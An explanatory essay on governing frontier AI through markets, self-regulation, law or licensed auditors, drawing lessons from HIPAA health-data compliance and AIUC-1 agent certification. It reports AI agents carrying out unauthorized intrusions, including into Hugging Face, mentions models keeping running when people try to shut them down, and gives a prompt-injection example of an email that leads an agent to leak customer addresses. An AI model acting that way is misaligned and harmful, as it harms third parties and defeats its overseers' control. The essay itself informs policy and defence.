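# Markets, industry or government: who should govern frontier AI, and what health-data compliance can teach

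## The question and the main answers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. In the United States, the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and work through multi-step problems without separate training for each task, so a hospital, a bank and a government department can all use the same model. People disagree about who should set and enforce the rules for these models. Some look to business customers, who can refuse to buy from a developer that fails a written standard. Others would leave the rules to the developers, or want the state to write and enforce them. Under a hybrid approach, the state licenses private auditors, who supervise the developers.

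No federal statute defines which AI models count as frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer of 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Operations can be counted, but they don't measure ability, so a developer that trained an equally capable model with fewer operations than the threshold would not be covered. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, looks at what a system can do. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's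 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those abilities are much closer to what people fear, but they are harder to establish because somebody has to test for them, and who should run the tests is a large part of the dispute.

The debate has intensified because AI systems have begun to cause damage that nobody told them to cause. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes frontier models that solve multistep problems without help and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).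 Hugging Face had no part in the test, so this was third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither sold nor bought the product. Such harm is a problem for any scheme that relies on buyers, because the people harmed have no contract to cancel.

Almost everyone agrees that the models are hard to inspect, but people draw opposite conclusions from this. President Trump told reporters in September that outsiders struggle to get into such complex systems, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," Duball wrote. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful. Both are responding to the fact that the companies that profit from the models hold most of the knowledge about them. The AI-safety textbook from CeSIA, a French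 AI-safety center, says that companies can often move faster than governments, but that competition may compromise their safety decisions and they may lack the legitimacy to decide for whole populations.

Some AI developers see serious risks themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that result doesn't show whether they would prefer to govern it through statutes, licenses or contracts.

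### A standard, an audit, a certificate and a law

The debate over who should govern frontier AI tends to confuse standards, audits, certificates and laws. A restaurant kitchen illustrates the differences. The standard is the written list of requirements, such as cold food at 41°F or below, a separate board for raw meat, and soap at the sink. The audit is the visit in which someone checks the refrigerators with a thermometer and records the results. The certificate is the card in the window. The law lets the city fine the owner or close the kitchen.

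Each of these can exist without the others. A hotel chain's contracts can require its caterers to follow the list in a city that has no such law. An audit can end in a bad report and no card. The card can stay in the window for months after the refrigerator has failed, which is the usual complaint about certificates.

The same distinctions apply to software companies. A compliance standard is a written list of controls that an organization says it meets, whether the list comes from a law, an industry body or customers. An auditor is anyone who is paid to check an organization against a standard and report the result. SOC 2, common in business software, is a private audit report on a company's data controls that an accounting firm writes for the company's customers. Vendors often advertise it as though it were a certificate, but customers have to read the report to learn what the accountants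 found.

For frontier AI, the list of what an auditor should check is still in dispute. At a Washington panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. He suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Schruers speaks for technology companies, which have an interest in undemanding audits, but he is right that the list must come first, because an auditor without one can only report an impression.

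A standard can also have force without a law behind it. The AI Risk Management Framework, a set of recommended practices from the federal government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, remains voluntary. But the National Law Review observed in May 2026 that companies increasingly use it as a baseline when they buy AI, investigate a supplier or draft a contract. If a contract requires a company to follow the framework, the company breaches the contract by ignoring it.

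### Five questions and four answers

The question of who should govern frontier AI combines five questions: who writes the rules, who checks whether companies follow them, who pays the checker, who punishes companies that break them, and who the rules apply to. People who agree on one of these often disagree on another.

Payment is a separate question because an auditor is under pressure to be lenient when the organization it checks chooses and pays it, a problem called the client-pays conflict. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the same panel that his colleagues are weighing whether to make AI audits mandatory and how to prevent this conflict when companies pick their own auditors. He said they would like to do it without expanding government, but the obvious way to stop a company from choosing its auditor is to have a public body choose.

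The question of whom the rule binds is part of an older disagreement, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described as a choice between regulating models and regulating their uses. Advocates of regulating uses say this leaves developers free to experiment without licenses or many technical standards. Advocates of regulating models reply that a few developers can handle compliance so that everyone downstream can use the technology as they like. If a hospital deploys a chatbot, rules on uses would make the hospital answerable for it, while rules on models would place most of that responsibility on the company that trained the model.

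The table gives the usual form of each position. Self-regulation means rules that developers write for themselves, individually or together, and have no legal duty to adopt. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private organization that a government has licensed or designated to audit AI systems.

| | Market standards | Self-regulation | Government regulation | Government-licensed private auditing |
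|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Customers and private standards bodies | The developers | A legislature, with an agency to fill in the detail | Government sets the outcomes; the IVO writes the detailed requirements |
| Who checks? | A private auditor, often an accounting firm | The developer's own staff, or an evaluator it picks | Agency staff, or auditors that the law requires | An IVO |
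| Who pays the checker? | The company under audit | The developer | Taxpayers or fees on industry; the developer, where the law relies on private auditors | Usually the developer |
| Who punishes? | Customers, who cancel or refuse contracts | The developer's board, and public opinion | An agency or a court, with fines or orders | The IVO withdraws its approval; government can take away the IVO's license |
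| Whom does the rule bind? | Companies that want those customers | Companies that sign up, for as long as they choose | Every developer the statute covers | Developers that opt in, or all of them if the law makes it compulsory |

The compulsory version of the last column is called a regulatory market. Government sets the outcomes, and firms must buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators.

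Under most of these arrangements, the company being checked pays its auditor. Licensing changes who may compete for the work and lets the licensor put an auditor out of business, but the company still pays. Government regulation avoids this conflict of interest only if public employees do the checking or someone other than the developer assigns the auditor.

Punishment varies more across the four arrangements, and harm to third parties is hard to punish. A bank will cancel a contract if an AI vendor leaks the bank's own records, but it has much less reason to cancel if the vendor's agents break into another company. An injured bystander can sue under any of the four arrangements, but only after the injury, and the law is unsettled. Duball noted that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing cited the lack of clarity about which laws might apply to harms from chatbots.

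Actual proposals mix the columns. The FRONTIER Act, as Crowell & Moring summarized it, would combine government regulation with private audits. Congress would write the duties, independent auditors would check compliance, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." Analysts at RAND, a research organization, sketched four compliance models for the narrower problem of securing AI systems. In one, the government enforces standards on developers of high-risk models. In another, an industry consortium certifies its members. Even in the self-regulation model, the government shares intelligence and technical expertise. The remaining model fits no column neatly because the government authorizes developers for federal use, acting more as a very large buyer than as a lawmaker.

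### Government as regulator, customer and user

A regulator sets rules for companies whether or not it does business with them. The federal government has set few such rules for frontier AI so far. Under an executive order of June 2026, it asks for a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. They may have welcomed it because a month of early access is a small burden for them.

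When the government buys AI, it writes conditions into the contract, like any other large buyer. This is formally a market arrangement, since a company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. But federal contracting turns policy into enforceable obligations, the National Law Review pointed out, and these often become expectations across the wider market. Unlike a private buyer, the government can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which bars it from defense work on national-security grounds.

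Governments use AI in their own operations, sometimes on the people they govern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups want Congress to investigate federal agencies' AI-powered surveillance tools, among other subjects. None of the four answers in the table automatically covers this use of AI. A statute binds public agencies only if lawmakers include them, and a private standard binds them only if they agree to it.

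Debaters switch between these roles without noticing, and policymakers sometimes do too. Press reports in early May 2026 described an order then under consideration that would have combined all of them. According to the National Law Review, it might have required government clearance before the release of certain models, tightened the terms on which agencies contract with and drop vendors, and restricted private companies' efforts to block government use of their models. A person who wants a strong regulator could support the clearance requirement and still fear the last provision, which would limit suppliers' ability to refuse the government as a user.

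### The United States in early December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the country had a voluntary accord, several state laws and no federal frontier statute. Six companies had signed the accord with Trump in September. On December 3 the White House said they would hire external auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Federal attempts to override state AI laws had come mainly from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can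 Erase State AI* (2026). The Congress that convenes in January will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but Trump opposes federal AI legislation and can veto it. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is revising it so that stricter state laws would survive. On December 4 the Associated Press found no consensus on the core of a federal law or on whether it should displace state rules. Nobody on the panel that Keith covered predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

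### Why health data

American health data is the most common comparison in debates about these arrangements, because a statute, private contracts, private audits and a government enforcer all act on the same companies. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its privacy, security and breach rules require a health organization to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any vendor that handles patient data for it. AI companies are already part of this system. According to Mondaq's *HIPAA In The Age Of AI*, in July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services cited an outside company whose chatbot works with patient information on a provider's patient portal as a clear example of such a vendor.

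## How health-data compliance works in the United States

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 to make health coverage easier to keep and to get hospitals and insurers to exchange claims in standard electronic formats. The same formats would make it easier to build large databases of patient records, so Congress added provisions on privacy and security. *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these protections as, to some extent, a "second-order policy priority" behind the wider reform. Congress also set itself a deadline for passing a separate privacy statute, after which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would have to write the rules. Congress missed the deadline, so HHS wrote most of what people now call HIPAA.

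### Three rules and their extension to vendors

The Privacy Rule, which HHS issued in December 2000 and modified in 2002, governs who may use and share protected health information. This is information that identifies a person and concerns their health, care or medical bills. Doctors and insurers may share it for treatment, payment and routine operations without asking the patient. The rule also permits disclosures for 12 public purposes, including law enforcement. Most other uses need the patient's authorization.

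The Security Rule followed in 2003 and applies only to electronic records. It protects three properties of those records, according to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*. Confidentiality means that unauthorized people can't access the information. Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys it without authorization, and availability means that authorized people can use it when they need it. A medical record can have all three properties and still be wrong, because a doctor with permission to edit it can make a mistake.

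The Breach Notification Rule dates from 2009. An organization that discovers a breach must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the organization must notify HHS within the same period, but it can report smaller breaches once a year. The rule exempts properly encrypted data, which gives organizations a strong reason to encrypt.

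At first, HHS could not penalize vendors directly. A billing company that lost a hospital's records might have broken its contract with the hospital, but the Security Rule did not apply to the company. The HITECH Act of 2009 made vendors civilly and criminally liable for security violations, and HHS wrote the change into its rules in 2013.

HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, has used this power. Mondaq's *OCR Clarifies Direct Liability For Business Associates Under HIPAA* describes two settlements. In 2016, an IT provider paid $650,000 after the theft of an unencrypted mobile device with no password exposed the information of hundreds of nursing-home residents. In 2019, after hackers gained access to the information of about 3.5 million people, a medical-records company paid $100,000, or about three cents per person, for failing to analyze its risks comprehensively.

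### Who is covered and who isn't

Whether HIPAA protects a piece of health information depends on who holds it. The law applies to "covered entities": health plans, most health-care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. It also applies to their business associates, the vendors that handle patient information for them. A provider, such as a therapist who takes only cash, can fall outside the law if they never send an electronic claim or similar standard transaction.

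Most consumer apps also fall outside HIPAA, because they work for the user and not for a hospital or insurer. HIPAA protects a heart-rate reading in a hospital chart but not the same reading on the patient's watch. OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, that HIPAA does not apply, according to *HIPAA compliant AI* by Cook (2026), a consultant. The Federal Trade Commission still requires many health apps to give notice of data breaches, and it can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

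More health records will soon leave HIPAA's protection. HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026, and by July 19, 2027, a hospital that can send a patient's electronic records to a health app of the patient's choice will have to do so. The hospital can't refuse on the ground that HIPAA doesn't cover the app, according to the National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026). The hospital is generally no longer responsible for that copy of the records once the app receives it. HHS declined to limit the requirement to apps that meet particular security standards, so patients gain control over their records but also have to judge whether an app is safe.

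The Privacy Rule also stops applying to health information once an organization removes the details that identify patients. The organization can either strip out 18 listed identifiers, such as names and email addresses, or have a statistical expert document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The Congressional Research Service lists as open questions whether the list of identifiers is out of date and whether the current requirements suit research that uses health data to train AI.

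### Risk analysis and "addressable" controls

The Security Rule contains few technical instructions. When HHS published a draft in 1998, many commenters warned that specific requirements would become obsolete as technology changed. HHS also concluded that no single set of solutions would suit organizations of very different sizes. It therefore wrote general standards and let each organization choose how to meet them, as its *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) describes.

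Each organization makes that choice through a risk analysis. It works out where it keeps electronic patient information, what could go wrong, how likely each problem is and how much damage it would do. It then picks measures that reduce the risks to a reasonable level, records its reasons, and repeats the analysis as its systems change. It may consider its size, existing technology and the cost of the measures, so a two-doctor practice and a national insurer can both comply while using very different measures.

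Under its general standards, the rule lists more specific controls, each labeled "required" or "addressable." An organization must implement a required control. For an addressable control, it first decides whether the control is reasonable and appropriate for its circumstances. Encryption of stored patient information, for example, is addressable. A clinic must encrypt if it decides that encryption is reasonable and appropriate; otherwise, it must document why not and adopt an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists. Addressable controls aren't optional, but the clinic judges its own reasons for not encrypting, and perhaps no one outside the clinic will review them until a breach leads to an investigation.

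In January 2025, citing a sharp rise in large breaches, HHS proposed to end this arrangement by making nearly all the controls mandatory. The department argued that most software now comes with encryption built in, so organizations should generally be using it already. Its investigators had also found that many organizations were not documenting their security measures. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* lists the other proposed changes, including a compliance audit every 12 months, multi-factor authentication, and written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours.

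The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organizations signed a letter asking HHS to withdraw it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. They objected to the timetable and the cost, which HHS had estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. In July 2026, the department moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The old rule remains in force. Congress allowed HHS to revise its security standards as often as once a year, but the department last did so in 2013.

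### How a contract carries the law

A business associate agreement is a private contract whose main terms come from the government. Under the Security Rule, the vendor must promise to comply with the rule and to report security incidents to its customer. It must also get the same promises from any subcontractor that handles patient information. The Privacy Rule adds limits on what the vendor may do with the information.

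The subcontractor clause creates a chain of contracts. If a hospital hires a billing company that stores its files with a cloud provider, the hospital signs an agreement with the billing company, and the billing company signs one with the cloud provider. The hospital doesn't need a contract with the cloud provider and may never deal with it. If the cloud provider hires another company to handle the files, the clause applies again.

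A company that handles patient information for a hospital is a business associate because of the work it does, even if it never signed a contract. OCR can hold it liable for breaking HIPAA's rules, and the hospital can hold it liable for breaking any contract it did sign. OCR can also act against a business associate that withholds records from investigators, according to Mondaq's *OCR Releases Guidance on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA*.

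The parties still have many terms to negotiate, including how quickly the vendor must report an incident. A large organization can experience more than 1,000 security incidents an hour, because the definition includes failed attempts, so reporting each one immediately would be pointless. But HHS found that vendors were too slow to warn customers about serious disruptions, and it proposed a 24-hour deadline for telling customers that a vendor has activated its emergency plan.

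The current rules also require hospitals to do little checking of their vendors. A hospital that knows of a serious violation by a vendor must take reasonable steps to end it, but it doesn't have to look for violations. It can generally rely on the vendor's written promise. Under the 2025 proposal, the vendor would have to supply an expert's written analysis of its systems every year and a certification that the analysis is accurate. Until HHS adopts something like this, a hospital that wants more evidence than a written promise has to ask the vendor for it.

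### Why there is no government certificate

HHS does not certify organizations as HIPAA-compliant. A software company that advertises itself as "HIPAA certified" got the certificate from a private firm, and the certificate doesn't prevent OCR from finding a violation. This is partly because the Security Rule's requirements depend on each organization's own risk analysis and change with its systems, so there is no fixed list for a government inspector to check. The rule requires periodic evaluations, but an organization can do them itself.

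Hospitals still need a way to compare vendors, and private audits provide one. The most common is SOC 2. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional body, writes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company being audited decides whether to add the others. The company also describes the system that the auditor will examine, so a customer has to check that the report covers the product it is buying.

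A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company had suitably designed controls on a particular date. A Type II report also examines whether the controls worked over a period, often three to 12 months. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the company has a suitable procedure. For a Type II report, the auditor also takes a sample of people who left during the period and checks when the company closed their accounts. Type II is much better evidence, though it still concerns the past and depends on the sample.

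HITRUST, a private organization that grew out of the health-care industry, certifies companies against its own list of controls, which draws on HIPAA and general security standards. An outside assessor approved by HITRUST tests the company's controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before deciding whether to certify the company. Certificates last one or two years, depending on the level. The review gives HITRUST a chance to catch a careless assessor, whereas SOC 2 customers have to rely on the accounting profession to do so. In both systems, the company under audit pays for the audit, which creates a conflict of interest.

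Since 2021, federal law has given organizations another reason to adopt private or voluntary standards. When HHS decides on penalties, audits and settlements, it must consider whether an organization had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months. These include practices based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. They can reduce a penalty or shorten an audit, but they don't provide immunity. The organization has to show that it used them, so a certificate alone may not be enough.

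### Who enforces the rules

OCR investigates complaints and breach reports, and can open its own reviews. It resolves many cases by getting the organization to fix the problem, sometimes with a payment and a period of supervision. The HITECH Act also requires HHS to audit organizations periodically. In November 2024, the department's inspector general found that OCR's oversight of the audit program had not been effective at improving cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*.

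Civil penalties have four tiers, based on how much the organization was to blame. The lowest is for an organization that didn't know about a violation and could not reasonably have known. The second is for violations with a reasonable cause. The third and fourth are for willful neglect, and the fourth applies when the organization failed to correct the problem within 30 days. The 2009 statute set minimum penalties of $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $50,000 per violation, and HHS raises the amounts for inflation. Annual caps limit the penalties for repeated violations of the same provision. OCR refers possible crimes, such as knowingly obtaining someone's records in violation of the rules, to the Department of Justice.

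State attorneys general can sue under HIPAA on behalf of their residents, a power Congress gave them in 2009. Patients can't sue under HIPAA themselves, but they can complain to OCR or sue under state law for negligence or invasion of privacy, and some state courts let them cite HIPAA as evidence of the care a hospital owed them. HIPAA overrides state laws that conflict with it, but the Privacy Rule lets states protect patients' privacy more strictly. Congress could likewise allow stricter state laws under a federal AI law.

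### A hospital buys a note-writing assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A small vendor built the assistant on a frontier model accessed over the internet, and the vendor stores the transcripts with a cloud provider.

The hospital needs a business associate agreement with the vendor, and the vendor needs one with the model's developer and another with the cloud provider. *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises hospitals to confirm that the agreements explicitly permit access by everyone in the chain. It also warns against using patient information to train general-purpose models. A careful hospital would therefore ban such training in its contract and require the vendor to impose the same ban on the developer.

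The vendor also has to choose a product that the developer's agreement covers. According to Cook, Anthropic signs business associate agreements for the interface that software companies use and for a special enterprise plan, but not for its ordinary subscriptions. Microsoft's agreement covers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service only when they process text. This vendor starts with a recording, so it would need another covered service to transcribe it. Developers can change these terms, so the vendor would have to check them again before signing.

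The hospital then has to do a risk analysis. It traces the recording, the transcript, the draft note and any copies in the software's logs, and finds out who can open each one. It should repeat the analysis when an update changes how the data moves. Its security staff will probably also ask the vendor for a SOC 2 Type II report or a HITRUST certificate.

If the vendor accidentally leaves the transcripts open to the internet and strangers read them, this system works roughly as Congress intended. The vendor must notify the hospital, which must notify the patients and HHS. OCR can penalize the vendor, and also the hospital if it neglected its own duties. A state attorney general can sue either of them. The hospital can seek compensation from the vendor, up to the contract's limit.

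Health-data compliance works much less well when an AI model that drafts medical notes makes a mistake. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin, the draft note says the patient has no allergies, and the doctor signs it without noticing. The hospital doesn't have to report a breach, because no unauthorized person has seen the record. The error probably isn't a failure of integrity as the Security Rule defines it either, since the software had permission to write the note. If the patient is harmed, traditional liability falls on the doctor who signed, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's chapter in Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026). The firm adds that many existing contracts severely limit the vendor's liability.

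None of the HIPAA paperwork requires anyone to measure how often the model invents or omits a symptom, whether it does worse with certain accents, or whether an update has made it less accurate. SOC 2's optional processing-integrity category covers accurate processing but sets no benchmark for errors in a clinical note. The hospital can run its own tests, but Chambers cites industry data showing that over 90% of health-care organizations use AI, while fewer than half have comprehensive policies for it or a dedicated environment for testing it before use. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use. It covers how a hospital manages its AI tools, including monitoring and staff training, but doesn't certify the models themselves.

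The gap is even wider for the risks that make frontier models controversial. A risk analysis should cover whether an attacker could trick the assistant into revealing patient records, because that threatens confidentiality. It doesn't need to cover whether the same model could help another customer attack a power company, or whether it would exceed its instructions as an autonomous agent. The developer may test for these things, but the hospital's contracts and audits don't depend on the results, so every company in the chain could comply fully with HIPAA even if the model had dangerous abilities.

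### The five questions, answered for HIPAA

HIPAA divides each of the five tasks between public law and private arrangements.

| | Under the statute and rules | Under contracts and private audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Congress in outline, HHS in detail | The accountants' institute for SOC 2, HITRUST for its own certificate, and the parties to each contract |
| Who checks? | The organization itself, and OCR, often after a complaint or breach | Accounting firms and HITRUST-approved assessors |
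| Who pays the checker? | The organization pays for its own risk analysis; taxpayers and penalties fund OCR | The company under audit |
| Who punishes? | OCR, state attorneys general and the Department of Justice | Customers, who can cancel a contract or sue for breaking it |
| Whom does the rule bind? | Health plans, most providers, clearinghouses, and the vendors and subcontractors that handle their patient information | Any company whose customers insist on an audit |

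The regime combines government rules with private checking. A hospital can't waive the law to get a lower price, and a vendor can't escape it by finding less demanding customers. But OCR sees only a small part of what happens inside these organizations, and most of the routine checking falls to the organizations themselves and to auditors they pay.

HIPAA's history offers some evidence of how well contracts protect data without a public enforcer. When vendors became directly liable, HHS expected them to need only modest improvements because their contracts already required them to protect the data. But the medical-records company that settled in 2019 had not even done a proper risk analysis.

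## The case for standards set by the market

Supporters of market standards would govern frontier AI with the private part of the health-data system: contracts, audits that customers require, and insurance. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to handle refunds. The bank refuses to buy one without evidence that it is safe, so the companies that sell agents improve them to win the sale, without Congress having to pass a law.

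### The arguments for leaving it to buyers

Much of the case comes from people who sell AI insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, says Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives," because his insurance rewarded safer building and punished reckless building. They think insurance can do the same for AI. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, and Trout was a consultant to it, so all three had a commercial interest. The investment fund Cosmos Ventures also has a commercial interest because it backs AIUC. Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* discloses this in an interview with Kvist.

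Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, make a similar argument for Armilla, another AI insurance firm. They write that "guardrails don't exist only in statutes and guidance" but also in the incentives that shape what organizations can confidently sell and buy. They cite Miranda Bogen and Tina Park, whose work for the Center for Democracy & Technology treats private insurance as another way to govern AI. The Center is a nonprofit that doesn't sell insurance, so its interest is better evidence of the idea's merit than an insurance firm's.

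The simplest argument is that large customers can refuse to buy. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, has said that "we need a SOC 2 for AI agents," according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC's standard. Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle also belong to the consortium. If companies of that size all ask for the same evidence, a supplier that can't produce it immediately loses a large part of its market, with no hearing or appeal.

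Supporters also argue that private standards change faster than statutes. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against it, whereas HHS last revised its security standards for health data in 2013. But private standards can be slow too. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, still publishes SOC 2 criteria from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the institute has now proposed an update and is taking comments until January 15, 2027. AIUC can probably move faster because a single company controls its standard, while the AICPA needs a whole profession's support, so a standard may change more slowly once it is widely accepted.

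Buyers also know things about their own risks that a regulator doesn't. A hospital knows that a missing allergy in a medical note can kill someone, while a retailer may accept an agent that occasionally refunds the wrong amount. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued more generally in 1945 that central planners can't collect all the local knowledge that people use in their own decisions. But a hospital that knows what a wrong note could do may have no idea how often a particular model will write one. Deloitte (2026) reported that 74% of companies plan to deploy AI agents within two years, while only 21% say they have a mature way of governing them. Deloitte sells help with AI governance, so it benefits from making the gap look large, but the figures still suggest that many buyers are not confident or well informed.

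The last argument is that market standards limit the government's power. If customers set the standards, no official can block a model's release, and a customer's foolish terms affect only its own suppliers, whereas a foolish statute binds everyone until the legislature repeals it. This is an advantage for anyone who fears the government more than the developers. The advantage is limited, though, because the government is also a customer, and its contract terms and supply-chain-risk designations give officials power over developers without a new law.

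### What a buyer can ask for

The cheapest instrument is the procurement questionnaire, a list of questions that a customer sends to a supplier before signing a contract. A bank might ask which model an agent runs on, whether anyone will train on the bank's data, and how the agent responds to malicious instructions. The bank learns only what the supplier is willing to write down, but it can make the answers part of the contract and sue if they turn out to be false. Questionnaires are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how demanding they are. They are also slow, and according to the auditing firm Schellman (2026), one-off risk assessments are holding up companies' purchases of AI agents. A shared standard lets the supplier answer the common questions once.

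ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages the risks, ethics, transparency and oversight of AI systems, according to AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026), a press release from a firm that issues certificates for the standard. An auditor looks for things like an AI policy, a person responsible for it, a method of assessing risks and evidence that the company follows up on problems. The auditor doesn't attack the company's AI to see how it responds, so a well-organized company can be certified even if its model is easy to fool.

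Independent accreditation bodies decide which firms may certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. According to Sensiba, the American body, ANAB, accredited its first certifier in September 2024, so US companies had to wait many months after the standard was published for an ANAB-accredited certificate. Schellman, Sensiba and AARC-360 have all since obtained accreditation, which shows that they expect demand but not how many companies have bought a certificate. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained a certificate in November 2025, according to CFO Dive.

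AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is the closest thing to the "SOC 2 for AI agents" that Venables wanted. AIUC launched it in 2025 to test the agent itself. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. One of the risks it covers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, someone might email a customer-service agent a complaint that also tells it to send back other customers' addresses, and an agent with poor defenses might do it.

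To get the certificate, a company first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC then tries to make the agent misbehave in thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. An outside auditor separately examines the code the agent runs on, its configuration and its logs (Sensiba, 2026). If AIUC is satisfied, it issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. The quarterly tests are a clear improvement on an annual audit, because a company can change an agent's model or give it new tools in an afternoon. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

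A company seeking AIUC-1 certification has a lot of discretion over what the certificate covers. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define an "AI agent," so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. A buyer therefore has to check that the certificate covers the version it will use. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance, which creates conflicts of interest. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by insuring agents they had tested badly.

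KPMG (2026) reports that its aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 technical tests for its certificate, including prompt injection and attempts to make it state falsehoods. An executive told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. That is encouraging, but the number of tests is weak evidence of how hard they were, and KPMG announced the result jointly with AIUC.

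AIUC-1 is still a small program. The AI coding companies Cursor and Lovable have certificates, as does Fieldguide, which sells agents to accounting firms. Fieldguide (2026) presented its certificate as confirmation that its agents operate safely in those firms' most important work. In November 2026, Sensiba described itself as one of only a few firms that could audit against the standard. Some established organizations have joined. BSI, the British standards body, sells audits of a company's AI policies and processes for the certificate (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is adding certificates to its public registry. Most of these certificates cover products for a particular job. A company can build such a product on a frontier model, but the certificate doesn't cover everything else the model can do.

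The standard could spread much faster through the accounting profession. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they called the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with an AIUC-1 certificate, including the quarterly retests. A bank would learn from the SOC 2 part whether the supplier controls access to the bank's data, and from the AIUC-1 part how the agent behaves under attack. Many companies ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so AIUC-1 could reach them as an addition to a report they already know. The offering is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

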